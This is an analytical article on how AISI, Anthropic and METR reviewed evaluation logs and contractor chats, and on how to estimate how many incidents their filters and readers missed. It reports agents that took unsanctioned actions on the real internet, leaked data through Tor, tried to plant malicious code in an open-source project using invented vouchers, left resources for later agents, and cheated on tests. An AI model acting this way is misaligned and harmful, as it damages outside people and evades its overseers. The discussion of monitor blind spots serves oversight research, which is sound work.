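On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI had run seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in total. Staff later found that an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the real internet in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The other 9 runs were therefore all of Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs.

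In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code.

With so few runs, AISI could check them all. It combined automated scans with manual analysis by experts, but does not say whether an expert read every transcript in full. That would have been a lot of work, since a timeline of the worst run alone covers 34.5 hours (AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison 2026).

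AISI does not report the reviewers' recall, but the size of the log means that at most 112 more runs can contain an unsanctioned action. If recall was 90%, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 3 missed runs, and at 50% it gives 19. Both figures assume that the reviewers' misses were independent across runs, but some runs were connected. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Reviewers who understood one of these runs would have known what to look for in the next, but if they missed a trick once, they could also have missed it in several other runs.

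The Tor alert came from network monitoring and did not depend on what the agents wrote in their transcripts, so the run behind it is a more independent positive test case than any of Anthropic's four. AISI does not say whether its transcript scanner flagged this run on its own. If it did, that one success would show only that recall is at least 5%, at 95% confidence.

AISI also announced an audit of its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. That audit would be more like Anthropic's September scan. As of late November 2026, no title on AISI's blog announced the results. In October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had introduced real-time monitoring and was resuming most of its evaluations. The monitoring may catch future incidents sooner, but it provides no new information about the old logs.

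AISI makes a stronger claim about cheating, which includes finding an answer by a route the test did not intend. In July, it wrote that its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no model had cheated undetected in the reported results. Manual review avoids the risk that a filter discards relevant records. But the claim still depends on how often reviewers recognise cheating, because they would have the same impression if they had missed some. AISI acknowledges that this assurance has limits.

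### 133 million contractor exchanges

The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that about 50,000 of the company's contractors generated around 133 million exchanges while the classifiers against biological weapons were off. The fault that disabled blocking also disabled logging of the flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

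| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The Next Web notes that Anthropic thought a threat actor could probably have obtained a job as a tester. The 30 random readings give a rough check on the second group. Because they turned up no misuse, the exact upper bound is 34 transcripts with misuse among the 378.

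We would need to know Sonnet 5's recall to bound the number of severe events among the exchanges it did not flag. It also examined what people asked but apparently not what Claude answered, so it could have missed a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

Anthropic may already have the data to measure this recall. The 378 deliberate tests that Sonnet 5 flagged were attempts to obtain dangerous help, and the testers presumably kept some record of which conversations were tests. The missing figure is the total number of tests. Sonnet 5 flagged 94.5% of them if there were 400, but only about 9% if there were 4,000. Testers may ask more bluntly than a real attacker would, so recall on the tests could overstate recall on real attacks.

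Anthropic concluded from the episode that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought, which is an appropriate response to a coverage failure.

### METR's statement on its own evaluations

METR investigates incidents at other organisations and also runs agents itself. In a post about attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) says that after an initial scan of its evaluations, it "currently [has] no evidence of any agents hacking third parties", and promises a more detailed update.

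This statement supports no bound because METR does not report how many runs it scanned, how it scanned them, or any test of the scan. METR is suitably cautious, since it reports only that it found no evidence of such an event and does not claim that none occurred.

### What outsiders need to calculate a bound

Counts are the easiest part to publish, but they are useful only alongside other information. A report should give the number of records that entered and left each step, including the number that people read. It should also describe each step in enough detail for someone else to repeat it: the search terms, the model and its instructions, the threshold for a flag, and the definition of a severe event. If publishing the full instructions would help an agent or attacker avoid detection, an independent reviewer could examine them in private.

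To estimate a filter's recall, outsiders need to know how many test positives there were, how many survived each step, where they came from, and whether anyone had used them to design the filter. Whether Anthropic's four incidents were used that way determines if they support a bound of 7, a bound of 145 or no bound at all. For a random sample of the discarded records, outsiders need its size, the step it came from and the number of events found. They also need to know how often two readers agreed, and how many known events the readers recognised without being told which ones were planted.

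For coverage, a report should add the share of activity that the reviewers searched in each system that runs agents.

The next table shows what the organisations disclosed in their announcements or, for the contractor chats, what The Next Web reported. AISI's technical report and Anthropic's Risk Report are longer and may contain some of the missing information.

| Review | Coverage | Rules | Counts | Test positives | Sample of discards | Reader agreement |
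|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs, July | Incomplete | Little detail | Start and end | None | None | None |
| 481 million transcripts, September | Types of log, no share | Outline | Two steps and final result | Four, from earlier scans | None | None |
| 133 million contractor exchanges | Whole affected period | Outline | Every step | None identified | None | None |
| 122 runs at AISI | All runs of one evaluation | Outline | Start and end | None | None | None |
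| METR's initial scan | Not given | Not given | Not given | None | None | None |

The most useful addition would be test positives that the reviewers had not used to build their filter. Organisations could get some of these from one another. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic have already let a small number of researchers on both sides read unredacted transcripts of the Mythos 5 attack. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident from its own evaluations, so anyone can test a scanner on it.

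If Anthropic ran its second stage on AISI's ten runs and flagged all of them, the result would support a recall of at least 69% and an upper bound of 3 missed events, provided the runs were independent. They are too closely related for that, so the evidence would be weaker. They also would not test the first stage, because every run with deliberate internet access would probably pass it. They would still be the first positives found by a different organisation using a different method.

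AISI could also supply simulated cases. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios to see which models would attack people unconnected with their task. They also resumed the original attack from edited summaries, with simulated responses from the outside world. In the resumed runs where the models attacked, they explicitly considered whether they might harm real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. A filter that relied on finding this reasoning would miss at least 43% of each model's attacks, which suggests that a test set needs to include attacks without such reasoning.

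### How to divide a reading budget

Suppose a log has one million records. A text search drops 950,000 and a model rejects another 45,000, which leaves 5,000 flagged records for people. The reviewers have time for 6,000 readings, or 300 hours at the lawyers' pace. They can spend it on flagged records, a random sample of all discards, and test positives that they pass through the whole chain. The next table compares three plans. It assumes that readers recognise every event they see but find none in the log, and that the chain catches every test positive.

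| Flagged records | Test positives | Discards | Most missed, if test positives are representative | Most missed, from random reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | No bound | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 940 | 1 | 3,200 |
| 2,500 | 60 | 3,440 | 5 | 860 |

The second plan is usually the best. Moving 60 readings from discards to test positives barely changes the bound from random reading, and it lets the reviewers measure recall. Test positives take time to make as well as to read. If each one took as long as ten readings, the 60 would take the place of 600 readings, and the bound would rise from about 3,000 to about 7,400. The plan would still be worthwhile, because neither bound is very reassuring when the events are severe.

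Although the third plan looks better in the last column, reviewers who read a random half of the flagged records find only half of the events that the filter caught, and most reviews are done to find those events. If reviewers can't read every flagged record, they should read the highest-scoring ones first and count the unread ones as discards when they calculate recall.

The reviewers should draw the 940 discards from both the text search and the model's rejects. If 300 come from the text search and contain no event, the reviewers can rule out events in more than 1% of what the search dropped, which is enough to detect a broken search. The other 640 can come from the model's 45,000 rejects, where they give an upper bound of about 210 missed events. Taking more from the text search would change the bound little.

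When the behaviour is common, as reward hacking may be, reviewers should spend more of their time on the discards. A sample of 940 discards has a good chance of containing a missed event if at least one discard in 300 has one. Reviewers can use the missed events they find to estimate recall in their own log, and rely less on whether the test positives resemble real events.

Reviewers should run the test positives through the automatic steps before anyone reads the 5,000 flagged records. If the filter misses several, they can repair it before spending 250 hours reading its output. They should leave some test positives out of this first run so they can use them to measure the repaired filter.

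In the contractor check, staff read 92 transcripts, which takes less than five hours at the lawyers' pace. Reading the remaining 1,105 flagged transcripts would take another 55 hours. After that, the most useful next step would be to trace the testers' other attempts and count how many Sonnet 5 missed. Reading 3,000 random exchanges instead would take 150 hours, and even if all of them were harmless, as many as 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges could still be harmful.
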